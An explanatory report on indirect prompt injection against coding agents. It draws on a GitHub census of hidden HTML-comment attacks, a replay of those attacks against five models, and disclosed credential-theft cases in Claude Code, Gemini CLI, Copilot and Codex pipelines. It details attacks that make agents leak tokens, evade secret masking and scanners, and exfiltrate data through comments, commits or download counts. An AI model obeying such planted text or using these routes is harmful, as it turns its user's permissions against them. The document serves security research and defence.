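# Prompt injection against coding agents, and how the agent's capability changes the risk

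## How a stranger's text becomes an instruction to a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads code, runs commands and changes files in a loop to finish a software task. A developer describes a bug or a feature, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent are examples.

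An agent at work reads a great deal, and people its user has never met wrote much of it: bug reports, documentation, borrowed code, messages from other programs. Any of those people can put an instruction into the text, and the agent may carry it out as though its user had asked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model in person.)

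A stronger model may recognise and ignore planted instructions more often, but when it does follow one, it is better at finding the password file, getting round obstacles and completing the attacker's task.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer called Ines maintains a small open-source library that reads calendar files. She keeps it on GitHub, a site where projects store their code and discuss it in public. A stranger has opened an issue there, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. The stranger writes that events on 29 February disappear. Ines starts her agent and tells it to fix the issue, number 212.

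Her request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Before the model can do anything, the harness has to assemble its context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex builds the model's context. The context opens with a system message, definitions of the tools the model may call, and general instructions. Codex then adds a message about what its command-line tool may access, any standing instructions from the user and the project, and a note of the current folder. Ines's own sentence comes last. Each message has a role, and the roles rank from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, and assistant.

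Standing instructions include rule files, which sit in the repository (the project's folder of code) and set out how agents should build, test and change the project. Codex reads rule files named AGENTS.md before it does any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. If a project has several, Codex joins them together, and later ones override earlier ones. GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) that Copilot's agent also reads AGENTS.md and the equivalent files for Claude and Gemini.

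The model responds with either a message for Ines or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the text of issue 212. The harness fetches the issue, perhaps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. It then appends the text to the context and queries the model again. The model goes on to request a list of files, the code that handles dates, a test run and a page of documentation, and the harness carries out each request and appends the result. After about thirty rounds the bug is fixed, and the model ends the turn by producing a message for Ines instead of another tool call.

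The agent keeps nearly all of its context as it works. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation grows so long that Codex replaces it with a condensed version. So a sentence that came in with the issue in the first round is still in the context when the model runs commands in the twentieth.

The agent may finish by opening a pull request, a proposed change that other people can review and comment on before it enters the code. This often triggers continuous integration (CI), a set of automated jobs that test, review or publish code in response to events in a repository, often with access to credentials. Some of those jobs also run agents, which starts the process again with different permissions and possibly no human present.

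Outsiders can write into this process at nearly every step.

| Step in the task | Text that enters the context | How an outsider gets to write it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness starts up | Rule files and saved notes | By contributing a change to them, or by publishing a repository that the user downloads |
| The harness starts up | Descriptions of MCP tools | By publishing a tool that the user installs |
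| The harness or model lists the files | Names of files and folders | By naming a file in a library that the project includes |
| The agent fetches the issue | The issue and its comments | With any GitHub account |
| The agent reads code | Source files and the comments in them | By contributing to the project or to a library it uses |
| The agent runs the tests | Output and error messages | By getting text into something the program prints |
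| The agent looks something up | Web pages and documentation | By publishing a page that the agent finds |
| The pull request goes to the build pipeline | Titles, descriptions, review comments | With any GitHub account |

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents for such entry points and found at least one in each. All eight kept rule files inside the project folder, and seven put those files' contents into the prompt without notifying the user. Three included a list of files in every prompt, so a file name alone could carry an instruction to the model before it opened any file.

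Some of these routes require much more of the attacker than others. In the threat model that *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) sets out, the least equipped attacker can only post issues, comments and web pages, and the next can also publish tools. The least equipped attacker can already use half of the routes in the table. On GitHub, it also matters whose agent reads the text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out that a project's maintainers write its README (the introductory page) and visitors' agents read it, whereas anyone can write an issue and the maintainers' own agents read it. Issues are more useful to an attacker because the maintainers' agents tend to have the project's credentials.

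Ines could also read issue 212 carefully and miss an instruction hidden in an HTML comment. GitHub doesn't display these comments, but most agents receive the raw text of a post, which includes them. Such attacks are rare so far. Nakibly and Babo counted about one in 3.3 million items.

### Why the model has no reliable boundary

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it is mostly solved. A visitor types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they fix the command in advance and the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value.

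David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no such fix. A model receives one long sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Nothing in that process marks one stretch of text as a command and another as material to read.

Issues pose a further difficulty because they are supposed to steer the agent. If the reporter writes that the bug appears only in strict mode, a good agent switches on strict mode. An agent that ignored every suggestion in every issue would be safe from this attack but useless to Ines. She wants an agent that acts only on the sentences that help with her task, and no parser can pick those out because doing so requires judging what they mean.

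The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In most early attacks, a user typed something to make a chatbot break its own rules. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone other than the user and named them indirect prompt injection. They put instructions in the HTML comments of a page open in a browser, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page, followed them. In most cases it kept following them for the rest of the session. They argued that reading untrusted text with a language model is comparable to running an untrusted program.

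Greshake and colleagues also tested GitHub Copilot, which at that time only completed code, using files the developer had recently opened as context. An instruction in a package's comments could affect its suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in a larger application. Copilot also could not run anything.

Their observation that an attacker may only need to state a goal and leave the method to the model has held up better. In one session, Bing Chat had instructions to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, and it came up with its own small talk about the user's job and pen name. A strong model can work out steps that an attacker would have to spell out for a weak one.

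Developers try to train a boundary into their models using ranked roles, in which a system message should outrank the user and the user should outrank a tool's output. To test how well models distinguish these roles, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to identify which role the model was assigning to a piece of text. When they labelled user-style text as tool output, the classifier still rated it as user text with 76 to 88% probability in four open-weight models, so the style of the text counted for far more than its label.

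The models' behaviour matched the measurement. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page, hid in the page a command to upload a secret file, and ran 100 attacks. The plain version of the attack worked 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one. When they added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56 and 70% on all of them. They conclude that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text comes from. Four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters are a small sample for a claim about mechanism, and the largest commercial models may represent roles differently. But the jump from 2% to over 50% is hard to explain if the models were reliably separating instructions from the text they were given to read.

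The order of instructions also affects which one a model follows, even without an attacker. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as two naming styles for the same field. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first 23 to 63% of the time. When an operator's policy at the very start conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model (a family from Alibaba) followed the later lines in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one instruction over the other mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. If that carries over to attacks, Ines can't count on her agent's report to show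 that it followed a stranger's instruction over hers.

Harnesses can wrap outside text in delimiters, label it as untrusted and add a warning. These measures help to some degree, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they are not a hard security boundary because the labels are also text that the model has to interpret.

### The confused deputy

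The stranger who wrote issue 212 can't open Ines's files, but her agent can. Computer security has long called this a confused deputy problem. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about a company that sold time on its computers.

The company had a compiler, a program that translates code into a runnable form. It kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to write debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy concluded that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the administrators, and had no way to keep the two apart, so it used the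 administrators' permission to write the user's output.

A coding agent is in the same position as the compiler. Ines has given it access to her files, a command line, and a token (a kind of password for programs) that lets it change her repository. The stranger supplies only text, but if the model treats that text as part of the job, the harness carries out the resulting tool call with Ines's permissions. Every access check passes because Ines is allowed to do these things. Agents in build pipelines can be even more exposed, since Nakibly and Babo note that any account can trigger many of them by opening an issue.

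Hardy's solution for the compiler was to have the caller pass along permission to write to a file together with the file's name, so that each action used only one party's authority. David C doubts that such a clean fix will work for a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable", and would rather limit what the agent can do once someone has deceived it. The harness imposes many of these limits, but its coverage has gaps. For example, Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside it and must enforce their own limits.

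### Four factors in the risk

A model that resists more attacks is often safer, but not always. Splitting the risk into four factors helps show when it isn't. The split is a convenience for comparing the cases that follow, and other writers divide the subject differently.

- **Exposure** is how often the agent reads planted text in the course of a task.
- **Compliance** is how often it follows the planted text, once it has read it.
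- **Completion** is how often it finishes the attacker's task, once it has started.
- **Damage** is the average harm when it does finish.

The expected harm per task is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ines replaces her agent with a newer one that follows planted instructions half as often. Because the new agent is more useful, she also gives it access to the system that publishes her library, and a successful attack now does three times as much harm.

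| | Exposure | Compliance | Completion | Damage | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | €10,000 | €1.00 |
| Newer agent | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | €30,000 | €1.50 |

Expected harm has risen by half, even though the newer model's compliance, which is what a security test would measure, is half the older model's. If exposure is unchanged, halving compliance lowers expected harm only if completion multiplied by damage grows by less than a factor of two.

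The example holds completion and exposure fixed, which makes the newer agent look safer than it probably is. A more capable model will probably complete more of the tasks it starts, including the attacker's. It may also work longer and read more, particularly if it is proactive, meaning that it starts tasks or takes further steps without a request for each. Damage depends at least as much on the permissions Ines grants as on the model. Higher potential damage can also increase exposure, because attackers have a reason to plant more text when an agent holds valuable credentials.

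An average also doesn't show the worst case. Here, the average harm of €1.50 per task comes from one disaster in 20,000 tasks, but many small losses could produce the same average.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

Most tests report an attack success rate, which can be measured per attempt, as the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, or per scenario, as the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works. A scenario is a particular combination of agent, task and attacker's goal.

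An attack's success rate per attempt can differ widely from its rate per scenario, which is the share of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios with ten attempts at each and sees 30 successes in the 1,000 attempts. The rate per attempt is 3%. The rate per scenario is 20% if the successes are spread over 20 scenarios, but 3% if they all fall in three. For either rate, the tester normally puts the planted text in front of the agent, which sets exposure to 100%. The test therefore measures compliance and completion combined, but not damage.

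Attackers can usually try more than once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a $p$ = 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes $k$ = 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving $p$ to 0.25% lowers that to 39%, but 400 attempts bring it back to about 63%.

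But real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Success depends heavily on the wording and the setting, so successes cluster. Ye and colleagues wrapped the same command in 212 framings and sampled 1,000 attempts. The success rate ranged from 2% in the group that the model least treated as user text to 70% in the group that it most treated as user text. Suppose, as an extreme case, that attempts always succeed against one target in 200 and never against the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 200 attempts at a single target succeeds is also 0.5%, instead of the 63% expected if attempts were independent. For a given average rate, variation between targets always makes the true probability lower than the formula predicts.

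Learning, by contrast, raises $p$ as $k$ grows, because an adaptive attacker (a person or program that revises its attacks in response to how the model behaves) uses each failure to improve the next attempt. An attacker with a copy of the agent can refine attacks in private and plant only the version that worked. An attacker without one has to practise on the real target, where David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal the attempt early.

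## Hidden instructions on GitHub: what a census of 145 million items found

Nakibly and Babo, researchers at the security company Radware, searched about 145 million GitHub issues, pull requests, comments and READMEs to find out how often people plant instructions for agents. They looked for text that a person reading the site would not see but an agent would receive, then worked out who had written it and whose agent it was meant for.

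Most of the material came from a crawl of every public issue and pull request opened between 1 June and 30 September 2026, about 95 million items. About 47.6 million more came from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, which extended the study back to August 2025 and added comments and reviews. GH Archive is incomplete (in August 2026 it held about 2% of the issue volume that the crawl recorded), so the trends over time are based only on the crawl. The census also included the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, which are users' bookmarks.

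### Why keyword search failed

Searching for stock prompt-injection phrases is the obvious way to find hidden instructions, and it works tolerably on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers for 3,963 such phrases. After manual checks, they confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches, about half.

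Nakibly and Babo ran the same kind of search on one month of GitHub data, using 3,721 phrases. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and anything by a repository's owner, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false. In 53 of the false matches, the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests for software that detects injections. Programmers discuss prompt injection on GitHub, so a search for its vocabulary also finds those discussions. Such a search also misses any attack in other words or another language.

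So they searched for hidden text instead of particular wording. They extracted only HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments. In READMEs, they also looked for invisible Unicode characters, formulas in the same colour as the page, and elements hidden by styling. The narrower search probably missed little, since 105 of the 107 repositories whose READMEs addressed AI agents used HTML comments.

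### From 4.9 million items to 2,281

Hidden text is common, and most of it is mundane, such as notes to human editors, commented-out passages and markers for other software. Two language models did the first sorting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, read each item's title and hidden text and was instructed to flag the item when unsure. The stronger GPT-5.6 Terra then re-examined the flagged items, this time with the repository's name included.

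| Stage | Issues, pull requests and comments left |
|---|---|
| All items in the search | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, after a filter for known bots | 4,902,477 |
| Items that Luna flagged | 34,448 |
| Items that Terra kept | 13,141 |
| Items left after the template check | 5,251 |
| Items that survived manual review | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the two models had kept. Many projects give contributors a template to fill in when they open an issue or a pull request, with guidance in HTML comments that are hidden on the finished page. GitHub copies the whole template, including the comments, into each new item. If a template tells AI agents to identify themselves, that instruction will be in every pull request and will appear to have been written by whoever opened it. The models were given only the title and the hidden text, so they could not distinguish template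 text from text a contributor had added. Nakibly and Babo fetched every version of each project's templates since August 2025, compared them with the hidden text, and found that in 7,890 items all of the hidden text came from a template.

Reviewers then checked all 5,251 remaining items by hand. Terra had labelled 1,019 of these as attacks, but only 32 were. It had put another 11 real attacks in a less serious category. A study that relied on Terra's labels would have reported more than twenty times the actual number of attacks and missed a quarter of the real ones.

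### The 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to turn someone else's agent against the person or project it works for, even when the text's author owns the repository. By that definition, 2% of the findings were attacks.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| A project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | An agent leaves a note to claim an issue |
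| Someone steers what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| A project restricts or exposes agents | 345 | A form tells agents to leave the human's section alone |
| Someone attacks another party's agent | 43 | An outsider asks a project's agent for its credentials |

The overall rate, 16 findings per million items, is close to the rate on the open web, about 13 per million pages. The READMEs contained four more attacks, two of which were renamed copies of the other two. One was an instruction for visitors' models to buy a digital token, added by the project's own lead developer. The other was an instruction for coding agents to carry out a long download and training run without asking the user to confirm. The researchers scanned another 250,000 READMEs from week-old repositories, because attackers might prefer throwaway projects, and found no attacks.

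Of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project runs. Of these, 17 targeted triage agents, which sort and label new issues, five targeted agents in the build pipeline, and two targeted code-review agents. The other 19 attacks addressed any agent that read the item.

The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal the agent's secrets. In 16, the attacker wanted to use the agent's privileges for some other task. In the remaining eight, the attacker tried to forge the agent's verdict, for instance by telling a triage agent that an issue had already passed review.

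One account distorts these figures. On 9 June it filed the same bait in eleven of its own repositories, asking any agent that took on the work to first star the account's projects and follow the account. Without those eleven, the rate falls from one attack in 3.3 million items to one in 4.5 million, and the share of attacks that address a particular agent rises from 56% to 75%.

Nine of the 43 attacks named the victim agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could only have learned from the project's workflow files. Nineteen targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Some attackers may have been researchers or bounty hunters, since six attacks sent data to services popular with security testers. Nakibly and Babo counted these six because real attackers can use the same services, but they excluded 11 harmless probes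 that were openly tests.

One of the odder cases involved a small Discord game bot that files players' feature requests as GitHub issues, which the owner has a coding agent implement. A player asked for a new command, with a hidden addition that would give the player a million points and hide this from the reviewer. The player didn't need a fake system message, because the agent's job was already to build what players asked for.

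### The Gemini CLI issue

The most elaborate attack targeted Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, whose repository uses AI agents to handle incoming issues. Someone opened issue 28575 there on 29 July 2026. A maintainer who looked at the page saw an ordinary bug report about the program crashing on startup if the user's API key contained special characters.

The raw text, which agents receive, also contained an HTML comment written as a maintenance notice and addressed by name to the project's duplicate-detection agent. It instructed the agent to use its shell tool, also identified by its real name, to copy the job's GitHub token to where later steps in the same job could read it. The token was to be disguised so that GitHub's automatic masking of secrets would not recognise it in the logs. The census recorded what people plant, so it does not show whether this agent obeyed. Researchers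 have shown elsewhere that agents in build pipelines can reveal credentials in response to issue comments and pull request titles.

The same repository received three other hidden attacks between March and August. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the first and last of the four attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart. That is very roughly one attack per 2,000 items, more than a thousand times the GitHub average of one in 3.3 million. The average is therefore a poor estimate of exposure for a prominent project that runs its agents in public.

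When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the item containing the attack. Some of the remaining attacks were in issues that maintainers had closed, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that searches old reports for duplicates can still read it.

### Notes that projects leave for their own agents

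Two thirds of the findings are hidden comments that people and agents leave as messages to their own project's agents, a use the researchers had not expected. These comments appear in 178 projects. In one, aidevops, several agents share a list of issues. To claim one, an agent posts a hidden comment with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. If its claim is the first, it gets the job. Other projects use the comments to hand over unfinished work, record the state of a task or tell an AI reviewer what to include in its report.

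Nakibly and Babo counted a marker here only if they had evidence of who wrote it and who reads it, and they dropped 502 markers for which they could find no reader. Insiders wrote 94% of the rest. Five projects account for 56% of this practice, but it is spreading quickly. Between June and September, the rate rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects in the crawl that did it rose from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no such growth, with monthly counts of 4, 5, 8 and 4 when the June bait issues are excluded.

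These markers are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can type one. Some would be worth forging, because 47 markers in 10 projects record an approval, a change that is ready to merge, or a check that the project skipped. A forgery's success depends on whether the program or model that reads the marker checks who posted it. Nakibly and Babo did not audit the readers' code for that check, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. The closest case was in Microsoft's agent-framework repository, where an outsider wrote a fake internal note to the triage agent in a made-up format.

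The practice also complicates the defence, because in 986 of the findings a language model reads the hidden marker as an instruction and is right to obey it. These jobs would fail if the model learned to distrust every HTML comment or if a filter deleted them all. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so that the agent receives hidden text from the project's members and bots but not from outsiders.

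### Replaying the attacks against five models

To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 to five models. Each model had a short system prompt for the relevant task, such as labelling issues, and four mock tools that recorded its calls without executing them. Each model received every item twice, once as raw text and once with the HTML comments removed, for a total of 430 runs. A response counted as compliance only if the model carried out at least part of the attacker's request and did not do the same without the hidden text.

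| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |

Attacks on Luna succeeded in 19% of attempts. It followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Seven of these eight failures occurred when it was acting as a triage agent, which is unfortunate because a project that runs a model on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap one. Khodayari and colleagues saw a similar pattern with injections from the open web, where compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text.

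But size can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, also followed none of the attacks. With five models from two developers, the effect of capability is hard to separate from the effect of each developer's safety training.

The models that resisted the injection did so in different ways. Haiku often finished its task and mentioned the injection. Opus returned nothing in about half the runs, so the attack failed but the issue also went unlabelled. That might be enough for an outsider who only wanted to stop a project's triage agent from working. In six runs Opus gave no answer even without the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible part of the report.

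A score of zero in 43 is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that followed attacks like these 2% of the time would still have a 42% chance of getting through 43 independent attempts without a failure. These attempts were not independent, since eleven used the same bait. The attacks were also fixed texts, some many months old, and their authors had no chance to revise them against the newer models. Public competitions, in which people attack models repeatedly, are a much harder test.

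The replay provides almost no evidence about whether the attacks would have been completed or done damage. Each model gave a single response, so the researchers judged longer attacks on their first step. A stronger model that fell for one of these texts might have got further with it than Luna, but the replay could not have shown this. The prompts also only approximated those the real projects use, and those projects may run older models.

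No attack succeeded once the HTML comments were removed. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the census had collected only attacks hidden in HTML comments, and the rule for compliance excluded anything a model also did without them. It does confirm that a simple filter would have stopped every one of these attacks. According to GitHub's documentation, GitHub already filters out HTML comments for Copilot's cloud agent, and it also withholds comments from people without write access to the repository. An attacker can get around the HTML filter by writing the instructions in visible text.

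### Attacks outside the census

Some attackers do that. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe two issues that an account called hackerbot-claw opened on 27 February 2026 in a repository of their employer, the monitoring company Datadog. The account presented itself as an autonomous AI agent. Its instructions were in the body of each issue, where anyone could read them, and were written with knowledge of the triage agent's system prompt and output format. The triage agent, which ran on Claude, identified both issues as attacks and carried on with its work.

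The same account also tried a route that the census did not cover. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reports that the account opened two pull requests that replaced a project's CLAUDE.md, the rule file that Claude Code reads, with its own instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both times. Over the same days, the account ran its code in several projects' build pipelines by exploiting ordinary scripting flaws, which did not require deceiving a model.

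The census therefore gives a lower bound, and the size of the shortfall is unknown. It leaves out visible text, source code, commit messages, rule files and private repositories. It would also miss any issue that its author deleted before the crawl reached it. If some attacks could make Luna apply a false label in the replay, others might have made it pass them as harmless during the screening, and no human would have seen them afterwards. The screening prompt instructed the model to treat the text purely as data, which reduces that risk but can't rule it out.

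Microsoft (2026) also reports injection attempts, including one in an HTML comment, in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors, but it does not estimate how common such attempts are.

Attackers have many openings. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,392 automated workflows that run AI models or agents, from 10,792 repositories. They confirmed that 496 of them, about 4%, were exploitable through text that outsiders can write. The census, by comparison, found 43 attacks in 142.7 million items. They also examined 1,033 ready-made components for building such workflows, and only 21 had an explicit setting for who may trigger the model. Their worked example is the workflow that labels new issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. The census found two attacks on that labelling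 agent, both from April 2026, and Luna followed both in the replay.

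## Comment and Control: credentials taken from agents in build pipelines

For their census, Nakibly and Babo recorded prompt injections that strangers had planted on GitHub, then replayed them to models that had only mock tools. Security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, used the same kind of text to make three widely used, working agents reveal their credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The vendors received the first reports in October 2025. Guan published the details in April 2026, in a post that ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces.

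The name Comment and Control is a play on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs malware and collects what it steals. Here GitHub is that channel. The attacker writes an issue or a pull request, and the agent posts the stolen credentials in a comment or a commit, so the attacker doesn't need a server.

### Three agents and three ways out

Claude Code Security Review is a ready-made pipeline component that checks pull requests for security problems. It copied each pull request's title straight into Claude's prompt, did not limit which tools Claude could use, and passed on all the job's environment variables, the named settings where pipelines usually keep credentials. Guan opened a pull request whose title told Claude to run commands that would reveal those variables. Claude ran them and reported the results as a "security finding", which the component posted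 as a comment. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which few people read.

Gemini CLI Action put an issue's title, body and comments into the prompt. The attackers escalated their instructions from the title to the comments until Gemini posted its own API key in public.

Copilot was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections around the model. One removed sensitive variables from the shell in which Copilot runs commands. Another scanned each commit for credentials before it was pushed, and a firewall blocked connections to all but a list of approved sites. Guan got past all three. The shell could still read the memory of neighbouring processes that held secrets. The scanner checked for the usual prefixes of GitHub tokens, so it missed them once Copilot had encoded the output. The firewall had to allow GitHub because Copilot delivers its work there. Copilot committed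 the encoded credentials as a file in an ordinary pull request, and the attacker could download the file and decode it.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's text | Title of a pull request | Title and comments of an issue | HTML comment in an issue |
| Trigger | Opening the pull request | Opening the issue or commenting | A maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot |
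| Credentials taken | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | Gemini API key | Three access tokens and a one-time job code |
| Way out | Comment or job log | Public comment | File in a pull request |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, but told Guan that the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the one command he had used and added warnings to the documentation. Guan points out that other commands give the same result, and recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and forbidding the rest.

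GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with code from Copilot showing that GitHub had meant to keep those variables from the agent, and GitHub reopened the case. It then called the exposure an "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it. GitHub now documents a filter for HTML comments that would stop this version of the attack.

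### Why a pipeline is more exposed than a desk

When Ines runs her agent at her desk, she chooses the issue, and her harness can require her approval before it runs an unfamiliar command. In a pipeline, opening an issue or a pull request can start the agent, and nobody is there to approve its commands. The Copilot attack is a partial exception because a maintainer has to assign the issue, but that maintainer sees only the harmless part of the issue.

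Vendors have sometimes made agents less cautious when they run unattended. Google's security advisory for Gemini CLI, reproduced in full in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two cases. In interactive use, Gemini CLI loaded a folder's settings only after the user had marked the folder as trusted, but in a pipeline it trusted every folder automatically, including one that a stranger had just submitted. In the mode that skips confirmations, it ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands, so a project that allowed one harmless command in effect allowed all of them.

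Vendors have also made mistakes in controlling who may start the agent. Claude Code's GitHub component has two modes, and GMO Flatt Security found that only one checked whether the account behind a request belonged to a person, so outsiders could trigger the other with text of their choosing. In the worst case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, an attacker could have put malicious code into the component itself, which other projects' pipelines download.

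GitHub limits the damage by default, withholding a repository's secrets from pull requests that come from forks, which are outsiders' own copies of the project. But an agent generally can't run without its API key, so maintainers who want automatic reviews of outside contributions have a reason to choose a different trigger that supplies the secrets. The default also doesn't cover issues.

### Failures of the model and failures of the harness

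Guan's attacks depended on both a model failure and a harness failure. Each model followed instructions in a stranger's text, and each harness left credentials where the model could reach them, along with a way to send them out. The harness failure would remain if the vendor swapped in a different model.

Elad Meged of Novee Security focused on the harness in a talk at Black Hat in August 2026. Meged attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own repositories with their default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a careless user. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes a common pattern in which one part of the harness marks something as safe and a later part uses it with more power than that label covered.

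Claude Code failed this way three times, each time after Anthropic had fixed the previous flaw. Its harness ran 23 checks on a command before executing it. The checks accepted one git option as harmless text, but git treated it as the location of a program to run. After Anthropic removed shell access, Meged extracted secrets with read commands that the harness approved automatically.

The last route went through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, from which Claude Code could fetch pages without asking permission. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record of this flaw, explains that the approval covered the whole domain, including files that an attacker had uploaded. Hugging Face counts each fetch as a download, so an agent could encode a secret in its choice of files to fetch, and the attacker could read it from the public download counts. Guan's recommended restriction on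 tools would not have helped, because these fetches bypassed it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.163.

Press coverage has made it unclear how serious that flaw was. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) lists the record's number beside remote code execution and credential theft, but the record covers only the leak through Hugging Face and gives it a medium severity of 6.0.

In Gemini CLI, the harness removed secrets from the process that ran commands, but that process could read them from its parent. Guan found the same mistake in Copilot. Google gave the Gemini CLI flaws the maximum score of 10 and stopped trusting folders automatically in pipelines. Maintainers of projects that handle strangers' text must now read Google's hardening advice and then declare the folder trusted themselves, so the fix still relies on them to do the hardening.

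The Codex attack used two runs of the agent in the same workspace. In the first, an attacker could get instructions written into the project's AGENTS.md rule file. The second run had more privileges and loaded the file as trusted. The model may well have failed in the first run, but in the second it used the rule file as its developers intended. OpenAI separated the runs into isolated jobs. Underhill notes that other projects with the same arrangement may still be vulnerable.

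### GitInject: attacks in live pipelines

The demonstrations by Guan and Meged show that attacks can work, but they don't separate the model's role from the harness's. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *GitInject* by running the same attacks on different models and through different routes. For each run, their software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits the attack and checks what changed in the repository. When the attacker's goal was a misleading code review, a language model judged the result and the researchers checked its verdicts.

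They tested eleven attacks on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, an open-source coding agent. Each provider's agent fell to at least one serious attack, and overall the attacks succeeded in 15 of 23 pairings with a workflow. In Cline's case, anyone who could comment on an issue could summon the agent, and it complied with a request to list the owner's private repositories. (Cline's developers had already suffered a malicious release after an attack that began with an issue title.)

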